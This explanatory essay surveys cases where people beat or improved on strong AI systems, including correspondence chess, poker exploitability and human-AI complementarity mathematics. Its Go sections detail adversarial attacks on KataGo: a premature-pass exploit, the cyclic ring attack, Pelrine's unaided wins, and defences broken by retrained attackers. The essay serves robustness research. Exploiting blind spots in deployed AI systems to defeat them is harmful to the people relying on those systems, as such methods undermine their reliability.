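# When people have beaten strong AI systems: the record, and whether it will continue

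## What counts as a human contribution that beats a strong AI system

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur at the board game Go, has repeatedly beaten KataGo, a program that the best professionals cannot beat in ordinary play (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult chess programs, about 98% of games in many tournaments now end in draws (Nickel, *Not all draws are the same*, 2025).

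Machines overtook the best people at chess and Go years ago. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. What people can still do against such machines, or alongside them, differs a good deal between the two games, and is different again in mathematics, protein design and weather forecasting. Some of this difference is real, but some arises because people use "beat" to mean tricking a program, out-thinking it, correcting it or telling it what to work on.

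### Terms

A *strong AI system* is a program that, at the date of the case, matched or beat the best unaided people on the task's usual measure, as AlphaGo did in 2016. (Philosophers use "strong AI" to mean a machine with a mind, which is a separate matter.) The comparison is with the best people because a "human" baseline can be far below their level. Researchers who test programs on old Atari video games usually report scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human baseline. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) compares that baseline, which is a beginner's, with the human world records. The records have a median of about 4,400% on this scale, while Rainbow, a leading program of the period, had a median of 200%.

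Machine-learning researchers usually call a problem solved once the best system, working alone, passes a human baseline. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) object that this tests only whether the system can replace a person, and they want evaluators to score teams of people and AI systems too. Even after a system passes the baseline, a person can sometimes improve on its results.

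A *human win* is a documented case in which a person's contribution beat a strong system, improved its output or found what it had missed. Pelrine's games qualify, as does a chess move that the best engines of the day (programs that play board games) had rated too low. The person does not have to be better at the task than the system.

Four more words concern teams. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and kept two of them apart. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that it does better than the best of its members working alone. In one set of experiments that they describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, a program managed 73%, and people who could see the program's answers reached 69%. The program helped the people, so there was augmentation,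 but anyone who wanted accurate answers should have sent the people home. When the same researchers switched to classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the program 73% and the two together 90%, which is synergy. (The bird program was weaker than the people, so this is no win over a strong system.)

*Complementarity* is the state in which people and an AI system together do better than either alone, as in the bird task. The difference from synergy is slight: complementarity describes the pairing, synergy the result. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, treat the two as one thing and write it as a pair of inequalities. Let $X$ be the truth, $H$ the person's judgement, $A$ the algorithm's and $F$ the final decision. Synergy then requires both

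$$\Pr(F = X) > \Pr(A = X) \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr(F = X) > \Pr(H = X).$$

If only the second inequality holds, the result is augmentation. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a task has more than two possible answers, a team may settle on one that neither partner first proposed. A team can therefore do more than choose which partner to trust.

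A *centaur* is a person and a program working or playing as one team, with the person making the decisions. An example is a correspondence chess player who uses an engine. The term is familiar from freestyle chess, in which players may use computers, and *Effective Generative AI* (2024) extends it to any close merger of formal analytics and human intuition.

Last, a *verifier* is an easy and reliable way to tell whether a proposed answer is right, such as a program that checks each step of a formal proof. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can check the answers. This is a rule of thumb, not an exact relationship. But if it is even roughly right, developers can use the same verifier that proves a person's win beyond dispute to train the next system to surpass it.

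### Four kinds of human win

Pelrine beat KataGo by exploiting a flaw. An exploit works against one particular system, or a family of similar ones, and the winner need not be better at the game. Wang and colleagues trained a program to attack KataGo. To check that it won through an exploit rather than by being a stronger player, they looked for a rock-paper-scissors pattern, and found that their program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat their program.

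People can also find an answer that the system missed. Jon Edwards, winner of the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, gives an example from his own play in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In a well-studied opening, the engines of the time ranked castling first, which left White a pawn up in an endgame that Black could hold. Edwards instead moved a rook, which led to a different endgame that was winning but too far ahead for the engines' search to reach. Unlike an exploit, such a move is good against any opponent.

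In other cases the system gives a usable answer and a person improves it. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, now known as the "broken leg", a formula predicts on good statistical grounds that a man will go to the cinema this week, and an observer who knows the man has just broken his leg overrules it. Campagner and colleagues describe such cases as relatively uncommon. A person who can overrule the system will also sometimes do so when it was right, so over a run of cases the person improves on the system only if the good corrections outnumber the bad ones. For a single object, such as a designed protein, one can compare the versions before and after the person's changes.

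The hardest contribution to score is the choice of question or method that made a system succeed. Michael Dennis, one of the researchers behind the attack on KataGo, devised a board position that gave KataGo trouble. That position inspired the team to start the project, and a training program then did the searching. The clearest test of how much credit a person deserves for such a choice would be to repeat the work without it. Where nobody has done that, the share of credit is a matter of judgement.

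One case can include several kinds of human contribution. In Go, one person picked the target, a program found the flaw, and another person learned to use it.

### Average strength and worst-case strength

A program can be strong in one sense but not in another, which is why an amateur can beat one that professionals cannot.

Write $u(s, o)$ for the result that system $s$ can expect against opponent $o$. A rating or a tournament score estimates the average of $u(s, o)$ over the opponents who usually turn up. Worst-case strength is the minimum of $u(s, o)$ over every possible opponent, including one who has studied $s$ and nothing else. If $v$ is the result that perfect play guarantees, then

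$$v - \min_o u(s, o)$$

is the system's *exploitability*, the amount that the most damaging opponent can take from it. The average puts almost no limit on this number. A program that always loses to one opponent in ten thousand and beats all the rest wins 99.99% of its games on average and none in the worst case.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, built a test player to probe some of the best poker programs of the day. The test player could query a program's strategy, so after each bet it used Bayes' rule to calculate exactly how likely the program was to hold each possible hand. It then chose the action with the best expected return, on the crude assumption that neither side would bet again. The best possible opponent would win at least as much, so the test player's winnings are a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

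The top three programs in that year's computer poker championship finished less than 0.024 big blinds per hand apart (the big blind is the larger of two forced bets). Against the test player, the programs lost several big blinds per hand, far more than the 0.75 they would have lost by folding every hand at the first chance. Programs had not yet beaten the best professionals at this form of poker, so none of these was a strong system in the sense above. KataGo is a strong system, and it has the same gap between its results in ordinary play and its results against an opponent that tests for weaknesses.

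KataGo's creator, David Wu, told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*, 2024) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on attacks against KataGo, has settled on the term "typically superhuman". *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard, calling a system "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not.

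Training doesn't close the gap because KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a program that plays only itself gets little practice in the strange positions a hostile opponent would steer toward. An idealised version of self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs stop well short of that ideal.

The distinction also limits what an exploit can prove. Pelrine's wins refute the claim that KataGo is safe from human opponents, but KataGo is still stronger than humans on average. In a field with no opponent, such as weather forecasting, a system's blind spot does harm only as often as the conditions that trigger it happen to occur.

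### Questions to ask of a reported win

Whether a win counts depends first on whether the system was at full strength. A Go engine plays better the more it searches, and programmers measure the search in visits, the number of positions the engine examines before a move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a late-2023 version of KataGo becomes superhuman at 64 visits. A win over KataGo running on fewer visits may not be a win over a strong system.

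Developers can also change a system between matches. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, beat the professional player MaNa in private. That version could see the whole map at once, except for the areas the game hides from every player. DeepMind then made AlphaStar move a camera around the map, as people do, and MaNa won the live rematch, though against a different program from the one that had beaten him.

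Who had the winning idea is a separate question from whether the person had help during play. Pelrine used no computer at the board, but he had learned the attack from the game records of a program that took about 14% as much computing to train as KataGo. Edwards describes one of his best opening discoveries as "human inspired and computer confirmed", and such accounts are rarely more exact than that.

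The two sides rarely have equal time and information. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest can be unequal: what each side can perceive, what actions it can take, its experience, the knowledge others have compiled for it, its computing power, its exposure to fatigue and fear, and its common sense. They conclude that only a machine practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human could give a person a completely fair game. That may be true, but an unfair contest can still be informative if we know which side had the advantage. In 1997 the imbalance was against Kasparov, who complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games. In the Go attack, the attackers had the advantage because they could query a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, while KataGo could learn nothing about them.

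One win shows that a person can beat a strong AI system, but calculating a success rate requires counting all the attempts, including any that went unreported. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack project's website, shows a game in which Pelrine beat KataGo with a second, different exploit, and notes that some earlier attempts had failed.

Edwards took his world title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move, and the other, according to The Spectator Australia, came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Neither win should therefore be counted as a discovery by Edwards.

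### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence about human wins comes in eight main forms, and they do not answer the same questions.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attack study: researchers search for a way to beat one system | A weakness exists, and finding it takes a certain effort | How often the weakness matters in ordinary use |
| Contest: people meet a system under set rules | Who did better that day, under those rules | Whether the result would repeat |
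| Test position: one problem with a known answer | A given version of a system misses the answer | How common such problems are |
| Long tournament series | How often people win, and the trend over years | The cause, since programs, players and rules all change |
| Case report: participants describe how a result came about | A certain kind of contribution has happened | What the system would have done without it |
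| Blind competition: entrants answer before they can know the truth | Who did better, without hindsight | How much of an entry came from the person |
| Experiment: researchers compare people, system and team | The size of the team's gain or loss | Whether the participants and tasks resemble skilled work |
| Service record: an organisation logs machine output and human corrections | What the corrections added in real use | Whether they would still add it with a newer system |

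Experiments come closest to measuring what a person adds, but they can miss some contributions. Vaccaro and colleagues included only studies that measured the person alone, the system alone and the team, so their results don't cover tasks that a person and a program can do only together. The participants were a mix of doctors, students and online pieceworkers. In more than 95% of the combinations, the human made the final decision, so the results apply mostly to that arrangement.

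All this evidence is selected before it reaches the public, because people report a win against a famous program more readily than the many losses to it that same week. Vaccaro and colleagues consider two kinds of selection in the studies they reviewed. They doubt that publication bias explains their results, because it would favour studies in which teams did well, and the average team in their sample did worse than its better member (by 0.23 on Hedges' $g$, where 1 is a full standard deviation). They are less sure that the choice of topics had no effect, since researchers may have studied tasks and arrangements unlike those in real use.

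Case reports and exploits don't offer that reassurance. They show that a kind of win is possible, and sometimes how it works, but not how often it happens, because nobody recorded the failures. Frequencies have to come from tournament series, experiments and service records, where somebody counted every game or case.

The filter can hide human wins as well as defeats. KataGo came out in 2019, and for about three years professionals and enthusiasts played against it and used it to analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited its weakness in that time. People were able to exploit it, but the record showed no wins of this kind until someone used a program to search for weaknesses.

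## When a weaker partner can still improve a stronger one: the mathematics

A person who is worse at a task than an AI system can still improve the system's results, as long as the two make different mistakes. The size of the improvement depends on the gap in skill, how often both are wrong on the same question, and what the team can do when they disagree. If nobody can tell who is right, the team must average the two answers or guess whom to believe, and a weak partner soon makes the results worse. Even a very weak partner does no harm if someone can check the answers, apart from the extra time it takes.

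### Averaging two estimates

Suppose that a person and an AI system both forecast tomorrow's temperature, and that neither runs too high or too low on average. Write $a$ for the typical size of the AI's error (its standard deviation), $h$ for the person's, and $r$ for the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. A team that gives the person's forecast a weight of $w$, and the AI's the remaining $1-w$, has an error variance of

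$$V(w) = (1-w)^2a^2 + w^2h^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,a\,h.$$

Plotted against $w$, this is a U-shaped curve, and setting its slope to zero gives the best weight on the person:

$$w^* = \frac{a^2 - r\,a\,h}{a^2 + h^2 - 2\,r\,a\,h}.$$

John Bates and Clive Granger published this result in 1969 in *The Combination of Forecasts*, where they tested combined forecasts of airline passenger numbers. The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, so it is positive unless they always agree. The sign of $w^*$ therefore depends on the numerator, which is positive only if $r$ is below $a/h$.

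If $a = 1$, $h = 2$ and $r = 0.3$, the person's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's. The best weight on the person is then about 0.105, which lowers the error variance from 1 to about 0.958. Equal weights would raise it to 1.55. If $r$ is 0.5 instead, the best weight is zero and the person adds nothing. If the person's errors are four times as large as the AI's, the person helps only when the correlation is below 0.25. In the table, $r$ stays at 0.3 and the gap between the person's errors and the AI's widens.

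| Person's error size (AI = 1) | Correlation must be below | Best weight on the person | Error variance at the best weight | Error variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.958 | 1.550 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 0.999 | 2.950 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.000 | 4.850 |

As the gap between the person and the AI widens, the gain and the margin for misjudging the person's weight both shrink very fast. Because the curve is symmetric, the person helps at any weight up to twice the best one and does harm beyond that. Someone whose errors are twice as large as the AI's helps only if their weight is below 21%, and someone whose errors are three times as large helps only if it is below 2.4%.

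The correlation between the person's errors and the AI's equals the threshold $a/h$ when the person's forecast is just the AI's forecast plus unrelated noise. In that case, the person knows nothing that the AI does not. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, recalls Granger's related point that even when two forecasters each make the best possible use of what they know, a combination can beat both if they know different things. An expert who reads the same data as the AI, but less well, has nothing to contribute to an average, unlike Meehl's observer, who knows about the broken leg.

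(Above the threshold the best weight is negative. With $h = 2$ and $r = 0.8$ it is minus one third, which cuts the error variance to 0.8. The team treats the person's forecast as a gauge of the mistakes that both are making, and moves away from it. That is a real gain, but hardly what anyone means by taking advice.)

### Combining people with image classifiers

Many tasks require a choice among labels, which cannot be averaged. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) derived a similar condition for this case and tested it. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 classes, such as bears, boats and ovens, and distorted each at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. They had 145 people make 28,997 classifications and rate their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each in four versions with different amounts of retraining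 on noisy images, classified the same images.

The researchers then combined the judgements of a person and a network, two people, or two networks. They used images with known labels to fit a statistical model of how reliable each kind of judge was and how strongly the judges' scores were correlated. The model then calculated the most probable label for new images. The people never saw a network's answer, so they could not copy it.

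A person and a network were more independent of each other, with a correlation of around 0.4, than two people (around 0.7) or two networks (0.65 to 0.75). Nearly all the people got certain pictures wrong that at least four of the five networks got right, and nearly all the networks got others wrong that everyone found easy.

Steyvers and colleagues count a mixed pair as complementary if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. This is stricter in one way than the definition used so far, because each partner has to be more useful than a second copy of the other. In their model each judge has a signal strength $s$, the average score of the right label divided by the noise. If the noise is the same for both, a person and a machine with correlation $\rho$ have a combined strength of

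$$\sqrt{\frac{s_H^2 + s_M^2 - 2\rho\, s_H s_M}{1-\rho^2}},$$

while two equally good machines with correlation $\rho_{MM}$ reach $s_M\sqrt{2/(1+\rho_{MM})}$. With the correlations that the researchers used for their predictions, 0.33 and 0.71, the person is a better second judge than another network only if the person's signal is at least about 72% as strong as the network's. (The person adds nothing at all when $\rho$ equals $s_H/s_M$, which is the threshold $a/h$ again.) Across 320 comparisons, the mixed pairs won only within a fairly narrow band of similar accuracies. Even with a correlation of zero, the model gives the band limits.

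So a strong system can gain from a somewhat weaker human partner, and some of the networks beat the people on the noisiest images. But the networks were 2010s designs tested on deliberately degraded photographs, so the experiment's lasting result is the general form of the condition under which a weaker partner helps.

Confidence ratings also helped. On the noisiest images, a mixed pair's score rose from 63.6% to 74.8% when the model combining their answers used both partners' confidence as well as their labels, and allowed for the mistakes each tended to make with particular labels. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two conditions for complementarity between people and language models: their errors must differ, and each must be more accurate when more confident.

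### What confidence cannot guarantee

These conditions make a gain possible but don't guarantee it. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers partners who each state a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The partners are perfectly calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which a partner gives 80%, exactly 80% turn out to be yes. A fixed rule then turns the probabilities into a decision, for example by averaging them or following whoever is more confident. The paper proves that every such rule will in some situations do worse than the less accurate partner, unless the rule in effect always follows the same partner.

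Suppose a person is 95% sure of their answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them, so the confidence is justified. The AI agrees with the person in 90 of these cases, and both are right every time. They disagree in the other 10, and the person is right in only 5 of those. The person is still 95% sure in the cases where the team has to choose between two answers, but is right only half the time. Knowing this requires a record of both partners' answers alongside the correct ones, which calibration alone does not provide.

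The theorem has one exception. It is always safe to follow a partner that is calibrated and completely certain. On this basis, Peng and colleagues suggest that one partner make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who doesn't know how good an AI's forecasts are and wants to use them without any risk of doing worse on average. If the person knew the AI's quality exactly, almost any new information in its forecasts would help. Without knowing it, the person can still be sure of a gain if the AI is at least somewhat informative and their errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, the person can be sure of a gain only if the person is inaccurate enough, or the AI reliably good enough, to offset the correlation. The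 same mathematics applies when a strong AI has a human adviser of unknown quality.

### When answers can be checked

A verifier, such as a proof checker or a test program, removes most of this difficulty because it supplies the certainty that Peng and colleagues' exception requires. Suppose an AI system solves 95 of 100 problems, and a person solves 40, including 2 of the 5 that the AI failed. If the verifier can tell which answers are right, the team keeps whichever answer passes and solves 97.

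In general, if the AI solves a share $p$ of the problems and the person solves a share $q$ of the ones it fails, the team solves

$$p + (1-p)\,q.$$

This is never less than $p$. There is no threshold to meet, and nobody needs to know the right weights. A person who is wrong 60% of the time would make any average worse but still adds two solved problems.

Without the verifier, the team can do worse than the AI alone. The AI is right and the person wrong on 57 of the 100 problems, while the person is right and the AI wrong on 2. If the team chose between them at random on those 59, it would lose about 28 of the AI's right answers and correct one of its errors. Even if the team chose correctly on both problems where only the person is right, it would beat the AI only if it wrongly chose the person's answer on fewer than 2 of the other 57, or about 3.5%. A fairly reliable check can also lower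 the score. If it rejects all of the AI's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones, and the team uses the person's answer after each rejection, the expected score is about 94, which is lower than the AI's own score.

Even when answers can be checked, it matters whether the person's errors are independent of the AI's. The person in the example solves 40% of all problems and 40% of the AI's failures, which is what independent errors would give. If the AI fails only on the hardest problems, where people fail too, $q$ could be close to zero. The AI can also be run again, and if the second run solves the same two problems, the person has added nothing that a little more computing would not have. If the AI's score rises to 99, a person who solves 40% of its failures adds only 0.4 problems per hundred.

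The theory therefore predicts that weak partners will stay useful longest where answers can be checked and people's errors are independent of the machine's. But that prediction assumes the AI system does not improve, and by Wei's rule of thumb, $1-p$ will also shrink soonest on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### Unknown weights, shifting correlations and copying

The averaging formula needs the right weight, and in practice someone has to estimate it from past cases. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that if the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts, estimating it raises the error variance by the variance of the weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the forecasts. In the example with $h = 2$ and $r = 0.3$, the whole gain disappears once the standard deviation of the estimated weight is as large as the right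 weight, about 0.105. With an ordinary regression, a team would need about 23 past cases with known answers just to match the AI alone, or roughly 820 if the person's errors were three times the AI's.

This is why forecasters often fall back on a simple average. The economist Elliott points out that Bates and Granger noticed in their original paper how hard it is to beat. But a simple average is safe only when the partners have similar skill. When the machine is strong and the person is weak, the sensible fallback is to use the machine's forecast alone.

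People who combine an AI's answer with their own in their heads face the same estimation problem, usually with less information. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, where the average team did worse than its better member, the typical participant saw 30 cases and was never told the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed these experiments and found tentative signs that teams did better when participants were told the answers. None of the experiments directly compared participants who were told the answers with those who weren't, so something else may explain the difference.

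Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, estimated the weights that people actually use. In the experiment they analysed, paid online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with an AI's answer shown to them. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. They scored 61% alone. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 88.4% by itself and 85.1% when a worker made the final choice. In a simulation, a better rule for settling disagreements raised the team's score to 87.7%, which recovered most of the loss but was still slightly below the AI's score alone.

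The correlation between errors may also change as AI improves. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model each partner as holding some of a common pool of clues, and define the overlap $\lambda$ as the share of the AI's clues that the person also holds. They argue that $\lambda$ stays roughly constant as AI improves, provided that each new system draws at random on the same sources. Even so, the error correlation in their model is $r = \lambda h/a$, which rises as the AI's errors shrink. With an overlap of 10%, $r$ is 0.1 when the partners are equally good and 0.3 when the person's errors are three times the AI's, while the threshold has fallen to 0.33. The correlation reaches the threshold when the person's errors are about 3.2 times the AI's, because the AI then holds every clue that the person has. Beyond that point, the person can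 help only with clues from outside the AI's sources, such as a doctor's observation that the patient looks tired.

Amin and colleagues also show that a person who treats the AI's answer as wholly independent evidence, and so counts the shared clues twice, makes the result worse once the AI is good enough. A person who weighed everything correctly would never do so. In a version of their model where the person's evidence is as strong as what everyone knew beforehand, double-counting starts to make the result worse when the AI's evidence is 1.4 times as strong as the person's if half the AI's clues overlap with the person's, and 5.7 times as strong if a tenth do.

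Measured values vary widely. Kong and colleagues estimated an overlap of about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. It was also lower for GPT-4o than for a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, so the overlap depends on the model as well as the subject. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5-generation models and found an error correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Part of the 0.96 is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could foresee puts both forecasts off in the same direction. They tried to make the models' errors less like people's with prompts that asked, for instance, for contrarian reasoning, but only one combination of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative.

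The last difficulty is copying, which does the most damage where answers can be checked. Suppose the person in the temperature example sees the AI's forecast first and reports the midpoint between it and their own. The correlation between the reported errors rises from 0.3 to 0.64, and the person looks far more accurate than before. The report contains no new information, but a team that knew about the habit could adjust the weight and recover the full gain. No such repair is possible with the 100 problems, because a person who reads the AI's five wrong solutions and accepts them never produces the two right ones, so the verifier has no correct solution to choose.

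## How human players beat superhuman Go programs

Go is the clearest case of people beating a machine far stronger than they are. The final score determines who won, and the researchers who developed the attack published their games.

### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

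A group with two separate holes inside it, called eyes, cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both holes at once. Players call such a group alive. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each side counts its stones plus the empty points it alone surrounds, and White usually gets a few extra points (the komi) for moving second. People agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Computer matches skip this step and count the board more or less as it stands, so a dead stone left inside enemy territory can prevent the opponent from counting the empty points around it.

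### How KataGo picks a move

KataGo has a neural network with two main outputs. The policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the best one, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A tree search then tries out sequences of moves, adding one position to the tree at each visit. On KataGo's own turns in the tree, the search follows the move $c$ from position $x$ that has the highest value of

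$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy's probability for $c$, $S$ is the number of positions already examined from a given point, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same method to pick the move that is worst for KataGo. KataGo then usually plays the move it has examined most.

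The search mostly examines moves the network already rates highly, and the same network scores the position at the end of each line. If the network misjudges a whole class of positions, search helps only when it looks far enough ahead for the damage to appear on the board.

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which had learned from more than 50 million games against itself. They estimate that without search it plays like a weak professional, and that it is superhuman when it searches more than 128 visits per move.

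### A program trained against one opponent

A person playing Black can win from Michael Dennis's board position by following a simple rule: connect two black groups whenever White threatens to separate them. When KataGo played both sides from there, Black lost 40% of the games. But an opponent would never let that position arise, so the researchers needed an attack that worked from an empty board.

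Researchers trained a second program that played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but the program had no access to the network's weights. Because it would have learned little from losing every game, training started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

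The first attack worked by getting KataGo to pass too early. The attack program took one corner and scattered stones through the rest of the board, where KataGo was far ahead. KataGo passed, the attack program passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have counted the scattered stones as dead, but under the computer rules they kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. KataGo lost 247 of 250 sampled games this way. At its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, when one more pass would make it lose by about 86.

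This attack used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Some people suspected that KataGo had merely passed its turn out of politeness, as a human would in a won game. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's human-style features, and that KataGo lost under the rules it was trained and set up to use. But the attack has little to do with strength at Go, and it stopped working once KataGo searched with 32 visits.

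The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still change the result. The patched version won all 1,600 test games against the passing program and played about as well as before. The patch did introduce a small flaw, because KataGo now had to move even in standoffs where whoever moves first loses stones. The researchers then ran the whole attack again on the patched version.

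### The cyclic attack

The second attack program captures rings of stones. Wang and colleagues describe one game in which it played White against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The program opened badly, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the program started a square of four stones that looked dead, and KataGo surrounded it. From move 74, the program slowly built a second enclosure outside KataGo's surrounding stones.

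KataGo's stones now formed a closed loop, with white stones inside and outside, and the loop was running out of liberties. KataGo could have saved it until move 189, with moves that the researchers think someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost the loop, which lost it the game. In such games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

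The attack program won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version. KataGo improved only slowly with more search. The attack program still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the attack program took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by a later, larger estimate of KataGo's training. A version of the attack program trained for about half as long already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits.

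The ring itself seems to cause the error. The researchers took positions with a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

The attack program is a poor Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points and beat the earlier passing program by more than 250 points each time. The ring program also played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's grade. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, even though they were human, and may have lost some games as a result, but its opening play alone would put it far below KataGo.

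That completes the rock-paper-scissors pattern. Ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C. Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that this assumption holds better in games like Go as the players get stronger. But it fails when a strong player faces an opponent trained only to beat that player.

The win rates also give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which is how far its average score against the best possible opponent falls below what perfect play guarantees. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average of 0.5, since a half-point komi rules out draws. The unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits averaged 0.027 against the attack program, so its exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5.

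### Pelrine's games

Pelrine played his games without computer help. In each one, he had to place a small group and lure the opponent into surrounding it, surround the opponent's ring of stones in turn, make the ring's capture certain before the opponent defended it, and keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo run by someone outside the team and the strongest program available on KGS at the time. In the game he lost, he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the program head starts of three, five and nine stones. With a nine-stone head start, a top professional would beat any opponent, human or machine, almost every time.

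Against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, he won six of nine games at 4,096 visits. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. In the KataGo game, he had the inner group in place by move 36 and the ring surrounded by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. The wins at 100,000 visits and with handicaps are individual games, so they show that a person can win under these conditions but not how often. The two series, though short, give a better idea of reliability.

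The program discovered the weakness. Wang and colleagues did not know of it until the program, after about a million training games, was already exploiting it. Pelrine saw what the winning games had in common, turned it into a plan, and adapted the plan to opponents that the program had never played. The program adapted only weakly. Without retraining, it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third superhuman program, ELF OpenGo. The comparison with Pelrine is not a fair one, because Leela Zero had 40,000 visits in those games, about ten times as many as in his series, and the attack program was using the wrong network to predict Leela Zero's moves. Other players have since used the ring attack against several top programs, including ELF OpenGo and Tencent's FineArt.

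### Three defences

A beginner can learn in a minute to stop the attack by capturing the stones inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. Training KataGo to do this has proved much harder. Tseng and colleagues examined three defences and trained new attack programs against each.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already begun the simplest defence, which was to train the program on ring positions. In December 2022 he started 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from ring positions he had set up by hand, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attack program was losing every game against KataGo at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack program further against the defended network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

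Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer networks. A retrained ring attack won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that attack to KataGo's training in February 2024, and by May the attack's win rate had fallen to 3%. Another attack, using a longer and larger ring, then beat the May 2024 network 75% of the time.

For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attack program in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its practice games against the latest attack program, and then the attack program trained against the improved KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attack program it had met, though it became slightly weaker in general. But a final attack program, trained after the last round, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a ring. The defence also requires a lot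 of computing, because finding the new attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them.

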